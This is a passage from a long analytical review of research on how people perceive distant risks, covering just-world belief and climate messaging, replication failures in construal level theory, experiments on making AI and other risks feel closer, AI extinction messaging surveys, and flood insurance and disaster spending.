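The main evidence linking just-world belief to future risks comes from Feinberg and Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They proposed that descriptions of global warming's terrible consequences threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable, and that people protect this belief by doubting global warming. Warnings often present children as the victims, which should increase the threat to this belief because children have done nothing to cause the problem.

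In the first experiment, 97 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, answered questions about their politics, their scepticism about global warming and their belief in a just world. They then read a news article that began with findings from the United Nations climate panel. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and the rest read one that ended with possible solutions, such as technology to reduce carbon emissions. According to Jarrett's summary of the results in *Apocalyptic climate change warnings can be counter-productive* (2011), the dire article made strong believers in a just world more sceptical, while the hopeful one reduced scepticism regardless of how strongly people held that belief.

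Only one of the two endings offered a solution, so strong believers may have been reacting to helplessness rather than to the scale of the disaster. The psychologists who discussed the paper on the blog Psych Your Mind (2013) similarly suggested that frightening messages might work well when they come with information about what people can do. They also wondered whether political conservatism, rather than just-world belief, explained the scepticism.

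Feinberg and Willer's second experiment partly answers the question about conservatism, because it tried to change people's belief in justice instead of measuring it. Forty-five volunteers recruited through Craigslist unscrambled jumbled sentences, which for some participants affirmed justice, as in "Somehow justice will always prevail". Everyone then watched two short films by an environmental charity. One showed a train speeding towards a small girl, and the other showed anxious children imitating a ticking clock while describing the devastation to come. Kaplan reports in *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* that the people who had read about justice prevailing were 29 per cent more sceptical afterwards than the comparison group, and 21 per cent less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

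Published accounts disagree about what the comparison group did. Kaplan writes that they unscrambled sentences saying that justice often fails, while Jarrett writes that their sentences had nothing to do with justice. If Kaplan is right, the difference between the groups might come entirely from the comparison group becoming less sceptical after reading that the world is unfair. Nobody watched a hopeful film, so the experiment couldn't show that the dire content caused the scepticism.

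Having people unscramble sentences is also an unreliable way to influence them. In a well-known 1979 experiment, unscrambling hostile sentences made participants judge a stranger as more hostile. More than twenty laboratories repeated the experiment with over 7,000 participants and reported in 2018 that they had found almost no effect.

### Why 97 people are too few

Feinberg and Willer's central claim is that dire messages increase scepticism more among people who believe in a just world. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of the message depends on the reader's belief. Testing it requires measuring the message's effect separately among strong and weak believers and then comparing the two effects, and each of these steps adds random error.

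Suppose researchers split 97 people into strong and weak believers, and half of each group reads one newspaper article while the other half reads the other, leaving about 24 people in each of four cells. The difference between the article's effects on strong and weak believers would have a standard error of about 0.4 SD, so it would have to reach 0.8 SD to be statistically significant, which is very large for a newspaper article.

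If the dire article really increases scepticism by 0.2 SD among strong believers and has no effect on the others, an experiment of this size would have only about a 7 per cent chance of detecting the interaction. If it did detect the interaction, it would overestimate its size at least fourfold. The researchers would need about 3,100 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detection. Using the full range of scores instead of dividing people into two groups would reduce the number needed somewhat, but 97 participants would still be far too few.

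A significant result from such a small sample is therefore compatible with a real but much smaller interaction, or with none. The second experiment had less than half as many participants and adds little evidence. The two results point the same way, but published results can agree because only the successes were published, as in the invented example of a hundred laboratories.

Climate researchers had little incentive to replicate earlier experiments. *The effects of a temporal framing manipulation on environmentalism* notes that published replications of environmental message experiments are rare, and that only about 1 per cent of articles in the leading psychology journals report replications of any kind.

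### Larger tests of climate messages

Ten years later, Feinberg and Willer proposed to check the result themselves. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), they and two colleagues called the original studies underpowered and proposed several replications with 6,860 participants in total. They also described the theory more carefully than most news reports had. A dire message should increase scepticism among strong believers in a just world if it presents the problem as unsolvable, but reduce it if it presents the problem as solvable.

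Both researchers then joined a larger project. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) began with five replication studies of three highly cited strategies, with 3,216 participants in total, and found limited evidence that any of them persuaded people. The abstract doesn't name the strategies, so this result can't be counted as a failed replication of the just-world experiments. In any case, the five studies averaged about 640 people each, which is enough to show whether a message works on average but not to detect a modest interaction.

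The team then tested the ten most-cited climate messages on 13,544 Americans. They submitted their plan to the journal beforehand, and the journal agreed to publish whatever they found, which prevents publication bias. Six of the messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points. None increased donations to environmental causes. The messages worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans, contrary to theories that predict large differences between audiences.

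Reinhart and Pobis (2026), in *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*, report that a dry, factual message, that scientists agree about human-caused climate change, was the most effective at convincing people that the world had warmed. Willer told them that he was "quite open" to finding that psychological techniques don't help change public opinion on climate change.

These results make the 2011 figures look implausibly large. If the comparison group in the second experiment averaged 2 on the six-point scale of scepticism, a 29 per cent increase would raise the average to about 2.6. That increase is equivalent to 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, three times the largest effect in the megastudy. The comparison is rough, because the 2011 experiment changed what people had read about justice, while the megastudy changed the climate message. But it would be surprising if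 a few scrambled sentences had more influence than any of the ten most-cited climate messages.

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, another megastudy, tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. It provides more direct evidence about dire messages, though not about just-world belief. The gloomiest message increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media the most, by 12 per cent according to Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). But it reduced support for climate policy among sceptics. Presenting climate change as something that affects people here and now increased belief in it the most, by 2.3 per cent.

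The fall in support among sceptics is the kind of backfire that Feinberg and Willer predicted. However, sceptics might simply dislike alarming messages from people they already distrust. To support the just-world explanation, a study would have to show that sceptics with strong just-world beliefs react worse than other sceptics.

Hopeful messages also did well in an American study that tested 17 approaches on 31,324 people. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports that positive messages were the ones that motivated collective action. This supports Feinberg and Willer's advice to be less apocalyptic, but the advice could be right even if their explanation is wrong, because people may prefer to join a campaign that looks as if it might succeed.

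### From "people get what they deserve" to "it won't happen"

Even if just-world belief were reliably linked to climate scepticism, this would not show that it makes people dismiss risks from AI. The belief that people get what they deserve implies that humanity is safe only when combined with the belief that humanity doesn't deserve a catastrophe. Someone who believes just as firmly in cosmic justice, but thinks that people have been greedy or reckless, could expect disaster. Some religious traditions teach that justice will finally be done at the end of the world.

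A little evidence suggests that people expect deserved outcomes before they happen, and don't just rationalise them afterwards. *Eye Movements to Audio-Visual Scenes Reveal Expectations of a Just-World* tracked people's gaze as they followed short stories about characters who behaved well or badly. Just before the ending, people tended to look towards a good outcome for the good characters and a bad one for the bad characters. But they were anticipating the next few moments of a story, and stories usually do end that way. Rubin and Peplau cite Cinderella and Pinocchio as examples of stories that teach children to expect deserved outcomes.

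One item on Rubin and Peplau's scale comes closer to a belief about humanity's future. It states that although evil men may hold power for a while, good wins out "in the general course of history". Someone who agrees can accept that terrible wars and dictatorships happen, as long as things eventually improve. The belief in compensation that Gaucher and colleagues studied is similar. Both beliefs would allow for almost any disaster except one that leaves nobody alive to recover, so they could make people take extinction less seriously than smaller catastrophes. None of the just-world experiments described here tested this.

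In his 2008 essay *Beyond the Reach of God*, Yudkowsky argues against the belief that humanity is safe. He admits that he once assumed human extinction was somehow not allowed, although he did not believe in God. He asks readers to imagine a universe that runs on simple mathematical rules, like Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. If the rules imply that creatures in this universe will suffer horribly, they will, because the rules contain nothing to prevent unacceptable outcomes. He argues that our universe is the same, and that people who have given up religion may still trust that something else, such as democracy or technology, will never lead to permanent disaster.

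This is a convincing argument against assuming that we are safe, but it isn't evidence about how many people make that assumption. The assumption also has little to do with whether people get what they deserve. Someone could think that life is thoroughly unfair to individuals, and score low on every just-world questionnaire, but still feel sure that civilisation will cope somehow.

*Optimism bias*, the tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence warrants, may describe this attitude more accurately. In a 1980 study by Neil Weinstein, 258 students compared their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were more likely than others to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. This result can be explained without assuming that the students believed people get what they deserve.

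Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that such results can arise without any bias. Suppose one person in ten has a 60 per cent chance of getting a disease, and the other nine each have a chance of about 4 per cent. The average risk is 10 per cent, so nine in ten can correctly say that their risk is below average. If the rating scale doesn't let the tenth person say how far above average their risk is, the average answer will look too optimistic even though everybody is right.

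We also learn little about extinction from comparisons with classmates, because nobody would fare better than average in an extinction. Optimism in how people respond to new information would matter more. In 2011 Tali Sharot and colleagues asked 19 people to estimate their chances of suffering various misfortunes, told them the average rates, and asked again. People revised their estimates more when the news was better than they had expected than when it was worse. If people treated AI forecasts the same way, reassuring ones would influence them more than alarming ones. But this was a very small study of personal misfortunes, and other researchers have disputed the method.

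*System justification* is more closely related to just-world belief. John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji introduced the term in 1994 for the tendency to see existing social and economic arrangements as fair and legitimate, even when they harm one's own interests. People who want to defend the present system have a reason to resist the claim that its most admired companies are building something that could kill everyone. That motive would give them no reason to deny that an asteroid was approaching, but optimism bias and just-world belief should affect how they judge both risks.

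In a 2010 study of system justification and climate change, Irina Feygina, Jost and Rachel Goldsmith found that people who defended the existing system more strongly were more likely to deny environmental problems. This accounted for much of the difference in denial between conservatives and liberals. The link disappeared when the researchers described protecting the environment as patriotic and as a way to preserve the American way of life. This result needs the same caution as Feinberg and Willer's because it is also an interaction. But applying system justification to AI requires fewer extra assumptions, since both climate policy and limits on AI would interfere with powerful industries.

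An experiment could separate the three explanations by varying the cause of a catastrophe and who suffers from it, while keeping its stated probability the same. Optimists should underestimate the likelihood of a disaster whatever its cause, at least if it threatens them personally. People who defend the system should doubt a warning mainly when it blames existing institutions. Strong believers in a just world should doubt a warning most when the victims would be innocent, and least when the disaster would harm only the people who caused it.

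Just-world belief has another problem as an explanation of why people neglect distant, abstract risks. Dawtry and colleagues argue that injustice threatens people's belief in a just world most when it is vivid, real and close to them in space and time. For most people, an AI catastrophe is none of these, so the theory predicts little defensive denial while the danger remains remote, and more once someone makes it feel real.

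## Experiments that make AI and other distant risks feel closer

If people neglect some risks because they are distant, making those risks feel closer should make people more worried and more willing to support precautions. Several research teams have tested this prediction. The best of their experiments did make risks feel closer, but the effect on what people wanted done about those risks was less consistent. The experiments about AI are also hard to interpret, because people who ignore a warning may be biased or may not believe it.

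### Construal level theory

*Psychological distance* is how far away an event feels in time, place, social closeness or likelihood. *Construal level theory* holds that people think about distant events in abstract terms and about near ones in concrete detail. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks about love and well-dressed people, but the day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get from her hotel to the ceremony.

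If the theory is right, an AI catastrophe in 2050 is hard to picture partly because it is far in the future. People would then give it less weight both because they discount later events and because they picture them less vividly.

Early experiments found that distance had a large effect on how abstractly people think. In 1998 Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing everyday things, such as locking a door, either tomorrow or next year. For each activity, people chose either a concrete description ("putting a key in the lock") or an abstract one ("securing the house"). Those who imagined next year chose abstract descriptions more often, by 0.92 standard deviations. Hundreds of experiments followed, and Soderberg and colleagues combined them in 2015 and found a medium-sized average effect. But in 2024 Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data, corrected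 for publication bias, and estimated that there was almost no effect.

Calderon and her colleagues then organised 78 laboratories to test the theory on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. They repeated two of the original experiments and adapted the method to the other two kinds of distance.

| Kind of distance | What participants imagined | Original effect (SD) | New effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
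| Time | Doing things tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Place | Living just outside their own city or a distant one | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social closeness | Someone like themselves or someone very different | no original | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend who had a 95% or a 5% chance of moving | no original | 0.03 |

The effect of time was less than a tenth of the size originally reported. People who imagined next year chose, on average, only a third of one more abstract description, out of a possible 19. Earlier experiments typically had about 70 participants, which gave them roughly a 5 per cent chance of detecting an effect this small.

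In a separate check, participants rated next year as about 1 standard deviation more distant than tomorrow, but this feeling of distance hardly changed how people described locking a door. The result for social closeness was the opposite of what was predicted, because the abstract descriptions also sounded nicer and people preferred nicer descriptions of someone like themselves. The effect disappeared when the researchers controlled for how nice the descriptions sounded.

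All four tests relied on one questionnaire, which covers only some of what the theory means by abstract thinking. *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, another large preregistered experiment, used the same questionnaire and found a bigger difference between imagining a day and a year ahead (0.28 SD). A true effect of a little over 0.1 SD would be within the margin of error of both results.

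An effect of that size can't explain why AI catastrophe seems so abstract. Distance might matter more for a strange event decades away than for locking a door next year. But a simpler explanation is that nobody knows what an AI catastrophe would look like, which would be just as true if one were about to happen.

Abstract thinking wouldn't necessarily lead people to neglect a risk anyway. According to the theory, distance makes people think about the purpose of an action rather than the steps it involves. Someone who thinks of AI regulation as a way to prevent disaster may support it more readily than someone who thinks of inspections and delayed products. The theory would then predict the same pattern as hyperbolic discounting, in which people approve a precaution years ahead and reject it when the time comes to carry it out.

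### How distant climate change and AI feel

Campaigners have often assumed that people neglect climate change because they expect it to happen later, elsewhere and to other people. UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023) mentions images of animals that most of us have never encountered, which make the crisis seem abstract. It also describes a review, *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023), which found little evidence for the campaigners' assumption. In opinion polls, most people said climate change was happening now and close to them. People who thought it was more distant did not necessarily do less about it, and attempts to make it feel closer did not reliably increase action.

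AI may not feel distant to people, since some of its effects already seem close. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that the average American worker sees a 20 per cent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years.

The public expects more advanced AI abilities to arrive later than specialists do. Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that began in April 2026. Respondents predicted when an AI model would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

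The public's forecasts aren't very consistent with each other. When the survey began, the best model could manage tasks of 1.5 hours, and the median member of the public expected this to reach 3 hours by the end of the year, a doubling in about eight months. At that pace, getting from 3 hours to 8 would take about another year, but the median forecast put it more than ten years later.

People may have expected progress to slow down sharply, and the two medians may come from different people. The pattern also fits *exponential growth bias*, the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling. If this bias is what makes advanced AI seem far away, correcting people's arithmetic would help, but a more vivid story about the danger wouldn't.

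### The As-If Machine

A more ambitious way to reduce distance is to have people imagine the danger in their own lives. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a program that helps people write a story about themselves in a possible future. The user answers questions about their circumstances. A language model then writes an opening scene, predicts how the imagined event would affect the user and arranges the effects into a plot. The user continues the story, and whenever they pause, the program suggests a few words they can accept or ignore.

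In tests of early versions of the As-If Machine, users who had only an abstract scenario struggled to imagine how it could begin and asked what they should write about. Sherman and colleagues had found that an invented disease seemed less likely when it was hard to imagine. The As-If Machine reduces this difficulty by supplying concrete details. In the finished stories, the program mostly contributed places and events, while users added thoughts and feelings.

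The first experiment, with 1,007 participants, was about science funding. One group spent about six minutes writing about a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist, caused by cuts to training grants. A second group read an expert-written story about a girl cured of cancer by a new immunotherapy. A third used the program to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 participants, used the same design but was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. Both experiments measured how close the issue felt and how strongly people supported policies to address it.

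| Effect of the As-If Machine (SD) | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with the expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The increases in closeness are very consistent, but the questions made them likely. One of the two questions about science funding asked whether people could clearly imagine how cuts might affect them personally. Someone who has just spent six minutes imagining that will probably say yes. These results mainly confirm that the program worked as intended, so the effects on policy attitudes are more informative.

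Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that attitudes changed less for science funding because people had already made up their minds about it. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security over the previous two years, and political ideology better predicted people's views on it. In the science experiment, the attitudes of people who knew little about the topic changed by 0.32 SD compared with those who read the expert-written story, while the attitudes of better-informed people barely changed.

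Differences between the experiments may also have contributed. The first measured policy attitudes with two questions and the second with seven. One of the two questions in the first experiment asked how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade, and imagining a wait for a doctor gives people little reason to change their answer. The expert-written stories also differed. The one about satellites described an attack, as participants' own stories did, but the one about science described a medical success rather than the effects of a funding cut.

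An effect of 0.54 SD is large for a few minutes of writing. If answers on a 0-to-100 scale have a standard deviation of about 25 points, the effect is about 13 points, whereas the successful messages in the 2026 climate megastudy moved attitudes by 1 to 4 points. The researchers measured attitudes immediately after the task, and some of the effect would probably fade. Graeber and colleagues found that stories lost about a third of their influence on beliefs within a day.

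The satellite result also doesn't show that distance had biased people beforehand, because many participants learned something new, especially that card and phone payments could depend on satellites. As one put it, "I realized that a lot of what I use works on these systems." Someone who learns this has good reason to think an attack would be worse than they had supposed, and to want more spent on preventing one. But people can't learn how likely an attack is by picturing it in detail, and the researchers acknowledge that the program could make an invented danger feel personally relevant too.

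These experiments used AI only as a writing assistant, and neither topic was AI risk. The public may know little about how an AI system could escape human control, as with satellite security. But AI gets a lot of news coverage, so opinions about it may be as settled as those about science funding. The method would also suit some AI risks better than others. People could easily write about losing their job to a machine, but they couldn't write about their own life after human extinction.

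Disbelief would probably also be a bigger obstacle for AI. In the satellite experiment, 29 of 78 substantive complaints were that the story was implausible, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". A story about AI taking over would presumably attract more such complaints. Some people also became absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of the policy. This problem accounted for about an eighth of the critical comments in the science experiment.

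### Earlier and later arrival dates

The most direct way to make advanced AI feel closer is to tell people that it will arrive soon. *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) summarises an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tried this with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected transformative AI to cause job losses, and each group was given a different arrival date (2026, 2030 or 2060). A control group read no forecast.

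Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about job loss or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Menon and Zhang found that the three groups that had read a forecast, taken together, were somewhat more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the control group, but no more supportive of the policies.

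This is a test of whether delay reduces concern, and the result looks bad for temporal discounting. Someone who discounts by 5 per cent a year should give a loss in 2026 about five times the weight of the same loss in 2060. Many of the respondents would also have retired by 2060, and couldn't have lost a job by then. Yet according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), 2060 was the only date that significantly increased worry about losing a job. (This doesn't prove that the dates had different effects, since the others may have narrowly missed significance.)

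Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible. This is plausible because the forecasts did little to change when people expected jobs to disappear. If someone reads that AI will replace workers in two years and still expects it to take twenty, the experiment hasn't shortened the delay they expect, so their lack of worry isn't evidence of how they discount future risks.

The experiment could also have missed an effect limited to a small group who believed the forecast. If one person in five believed the 2026 date and became half a standard deviation (SD) more worried, while nobody else reacted, the average would rise by only 0.1 SD. With about 610 people in each group, the experiment would have had roughly a 40 per cent chance of detecting this. Comparing only the believers with the control group wouldn't solve the problem, because people who already worry about AI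 are probably more willing to believe an alarming forecast.

It was reasonable to doubt the earliest date, because rapid replacement in 2026 would have required a very abrupt change. Hartley and colleagues estimate that fewer than four in ten American workers were using AI at the end of 2025. Repeating the experiment might give a different result now that the average worker thinks there is a real chance of losing their job to AI soon.

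The forecasts did raise concern when Menon and Zhang combined the groups, so the lack of support for new policies needs a separate explanation. People can worry about automation but think a basic income is too expensive or retraining doesn't work. The increase in concern was also modest, so any effect on policy views may have been too small to detect.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

Some critics argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation and making biased decisions. Their argument applies the idea of a finite pool of worry to AI, with concern about one danger crowding out concern about another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some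 in Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none.

The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The increase was about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third experiments. The third experiment also asked the question on a ten-point scale, where the increase was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

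The experiments found no consistent sign that headlines about extinction distract people from AI's immediate harms. In the first, the headlines made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. The second gave the critics their best evidence: people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed significance after correction. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall as large as the one in the second experiment is unlikely.

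These results suggest that worry about AI can change. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't establish what happens to institutional agendas, funding or regulators' attention.

Participants in every group thought that immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones. This isn't evidence of bias, since the question was about the next ten years and some of the immediate harms were already happening. It is more puzzling that when Hoes and Gilardi asked how significant each outcome would be if it occurred, people rated catastrophic outcomes about the same as immediate harms. Distance can't easily explain this, because people were asked to suppose that the outcome had happened. They may have been insensitive to the scale of the harm, which is one of the biases on Andrew Critch's list. The rating scale may also be part of the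 explanation, since someone who gives misinformation an 8 can't give extinction more than a 10.

The effect of the extinction headlines on people's views of AI could also have several causes. Readers may have responded to the vivid language or given more weight to a danger they had just been thinking about. They may also have learned that serious people believe AI could be catastrophic, which is a sensible reason to take the possibility more seriously. The control group read nothing, so the experiments can't separate these explanations.

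### Which warnings people find compelling

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages about AI in a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered six themes, with three on each: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

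Messages about jobs did best on average, followed closely by those about children. Existential risk ranked last overall and was among the two weakest themes in most groups, but it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weakness of extinction messages: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble engaging with dangers unconnected to their experience. The last is close to the claims about vividness and psychological distance. The survey did not test any of these explanations, and some of its other results don't fit them neatly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, even though such weapons also remind people of death and are remote from most people's lives, while messages about inequality, which is part of ordinary life, did poorly.

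Disbelief explains the result at least as well. People who think AI is very unlikely to cause extinction will find a message about it uncompelling, however clearly they can picture the end of the world. To show whether bias played any part, the survey needed to ask how likely people thought each danger was.

The method also has limits as a guide to persuasion. Participants pick the best and worst of four messages, so something has to rank last even if every message works. The ranking can't show whether reading about extinction makes people more or less likely to contact a politician than reading nothing. People may also misjudge what persuades them, as participants did in the 1988 experiments when they overrated vivid messages. With only three messages per theme, one poorly rated message can greatly lower the theme's average. The low average for mental health was largely due to a single message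 about an AI therapist.

Trippenbach and colleagues also found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through several prominent warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025 after news reports about young people who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. This fits the availability heuristic, because the reports gave people a real example to remember. But the deaths were also new evidence that chatbots could do serious harm, and a problem that existing institutions could act on immediately. The rise in searches doesn't show that people overestimated how common such deaths were or became more interested in preventing other dangers from AI.

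### An evening at Harvard

Extinction messages may work better when people have time to hear the argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions.

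Of about 180 people who attended, 89 answered the survey both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if companies continued largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

Participants' estimates changed less than the change in the medians implies. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent, and the medians are the midpoints of those ranges, so the median rose 20 points when a few people near the middle of the group moved up one range. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of participants gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

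There was no control group, so other things could explain the rise. The audience had just heard a speaker argue that AI was likely to kill everyone, and some may have felt they ought to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If unconvinced people were less likely to fill in the second, the results would exaggerate the event's influence.

Estimates changed most among people who had previously heard little about the subject. Nine of these 15 people raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Learning would produce this pattern, because newcomers had the most to learn. The focusing illusion would too, because they were also the least used to thinking about AI catastrophe and had just spent an hour doing so. A second survey a month later would help distinguish the two, since the effect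 of a good argument should last longer than the effect of an hour's concentration.

Before the talk, 93 per cent of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording. After the talk, 96 per cent agreed. The survey had no question about whether they intended to do anything about the risk.

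## How people and governments prepare for rare disasters

The Harvard audience and most participants in the experiments on vividness, delay and distance gave up nothing by answering. But homeowners who skip flood insurance can lose their savings, and governments that neglect flood defences can lose whole neighbourhoods. Both tend to prepare little before a disaster, do more straight after it and then lose interest. This pattern is well documented, but some of its possible causes don't involve a bias.

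### Flood insurance

American home insurance doesn't cover flood damage, so homeowners choose each year whether to buy a separate policy through a federal programme. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used the programme's records to see how purchases change after a flood serious enough for the president to declare a disaster. A flood doesn't change the price of insurance or make another flood more likely the next year, so a change in purchases should mostly reflect a change in how people see the risk.

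The number of policies per person was steady before a flood, rose by 8 per cent in the year of the flood and peaked the year after at 9 per cent above its earlier level. It then declined, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from its level before the flood. These increases are relative, so if 250 of a town's 1,000 households had insurance before the flood, about 272 would have it at the peak and more than 700 still wouldn't.

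Even this modest rise is surprising, because one more flood adds little information when a town has decades of records. Suppose a town has 50 years of records, and residents estimate the annual chance of a flood by dividing the number of floods by the number of years. A flood in the 51st year adds 1/51, or 2 percentage points, to their estimate. Ten years later it still adds 1/61, or 1.6 points. Now suppose residents give each year's experience 20 per cent less weight with every year that passes. Their estimate then rests on the equivalent of only five years of records, so the flood adds 20 points at first but only about 2 points ten years later.

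Gallagher compared two kinds of learning model with flood insurance records. The model that gave all past floods equal weight generally predicted too small a jump in take-up after a flood and too slow a decline afterwards. Models that gave recent floods more weight fitted the records better.

This doesn't prove that people forget. Americans move so often that the records could also fit a model in which residents know only about floods that happened since they moved in. These residents would be judging from too small a sample, as in the gambling experiments. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Insurance declined faster in towns with growing populations, which have more newcomers, but the response in counties with high in-migration was not significantly different from that in other counties.

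Television coverage of floods provides better evidence for the availability heuristic. Flood insurance purchases also rose in dry communities that shared a television market with a flooded one, by about a third as much as in the flooded communities. Local stations in affected markets broadcast more than three times as many flood stories as those elsewhere. Viewers responded as strongly to distant floods as to nearby ones, and no more strongly when a flood hit the county whose flood history was most like their own. People carefully learning about their own risk should have taken these differences into account.

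### Required insurance and new information

Some households buy flood insurance after a flood because those in high-risk areas must do so if they accept federal disaster grants. *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?* (Kousky, 2017) found that a hurricane on the Atlantic or Gulf coast between 2001 and 2010 increased the number of policies by 7.2 per cent, an effect that disappeared within three years. Excluding policies that the aid rules required, the increase was only 1.5 per cent.

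Gallagher's calculation that 97 per cent of insured homeowners had bought their policies by choice is compatible with Kousky's result, because his figure covers all policies and Kousky's result concerns only the extra ones. If a town had 100 voluntary policies and gained seven more after a hurricane, five or six of them compulsory, about 95 per cent of the total would still be voluntary. Kousky's finding suggests that much of the rise in policies in flooded communities had little to do with beliefs. It can't explain the rise in places where people only saw the flood on television, because they had no flood damage to claim for.

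After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the flood's effect on insurance take-up depended on what people already knew about the risk. Petkov and Ortega (2024), in *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery*, found that take-up rose sharply inside the official flood zone, where the annual chance of a flood is at least 1 per cent, but returned to its earlier level after three years. They attribute this rise to the rules for disaster aid. Just outside the zone, where about 30 per cent of buildings within 250 metres of it had flooded, the increase lasted a decade or more.

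If purchases depended only on how fresh the memory was, they should have declined in both places. Petkov and Ortega think people outside the zone learned something new, since the official map had suggested they were fairly safe. Cheaper policies were also available there, which made insurance easier to keep. In the published version, *Learning from experience* (2025), they argue that more detailed information about flood risk could persuade people to buy insurance before a disaster.

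### Voters and disaster spending

Governments can do more than households to prevent floods, but they may have less incentive to. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in American counties with votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points. When spending on preparation, such as flood control, rose by the same amount, the party appeared to lose 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 0.35 points either way. Preparation may have had no effect on votes, but it almost certainly didn't win as many as relief did.

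The preparation seems to have worked well. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1 per cent ($6.7 million) more on it over two presidential terms reduced damage in the next term by 0.105 per cent ($49.4 million), or about $7.37 for each dollar spent. They valued a dollar of preparation at about $15 after including savings in later terms and allowing for interest and for defences wearing out. Yet between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparation and $3.05 billion a year on relief.

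The $15 figure is an estimate, and the true return could be anywhere from about $3 to $27 because the effect on damage is statistically uncertain. Even $3 would be a good return. The figure is also an average, and the next dollar would probably achieve less if officials had already chosen the most urgent projects.

Healy and Malhotra found little sign that voters were simply short-sighted, although their paper's title calls voters myopic. Spending in the year before an election won about as many votes as spending over three years, and voters ignored preparation even when a project began and ended within one presidential term. These tests can't rule out temporal discounting, because they measure how voters judge past spending and not how much they discount the damage that a levee will prevent in twenty years.

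A better-supported explanation is that voters reward money they receive themselves. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not. Nearly all spending on preparation also went to shared needs. The 0.4 per cent that went to individuals was too little to show whether voters would reward preparation that benefited them personally.

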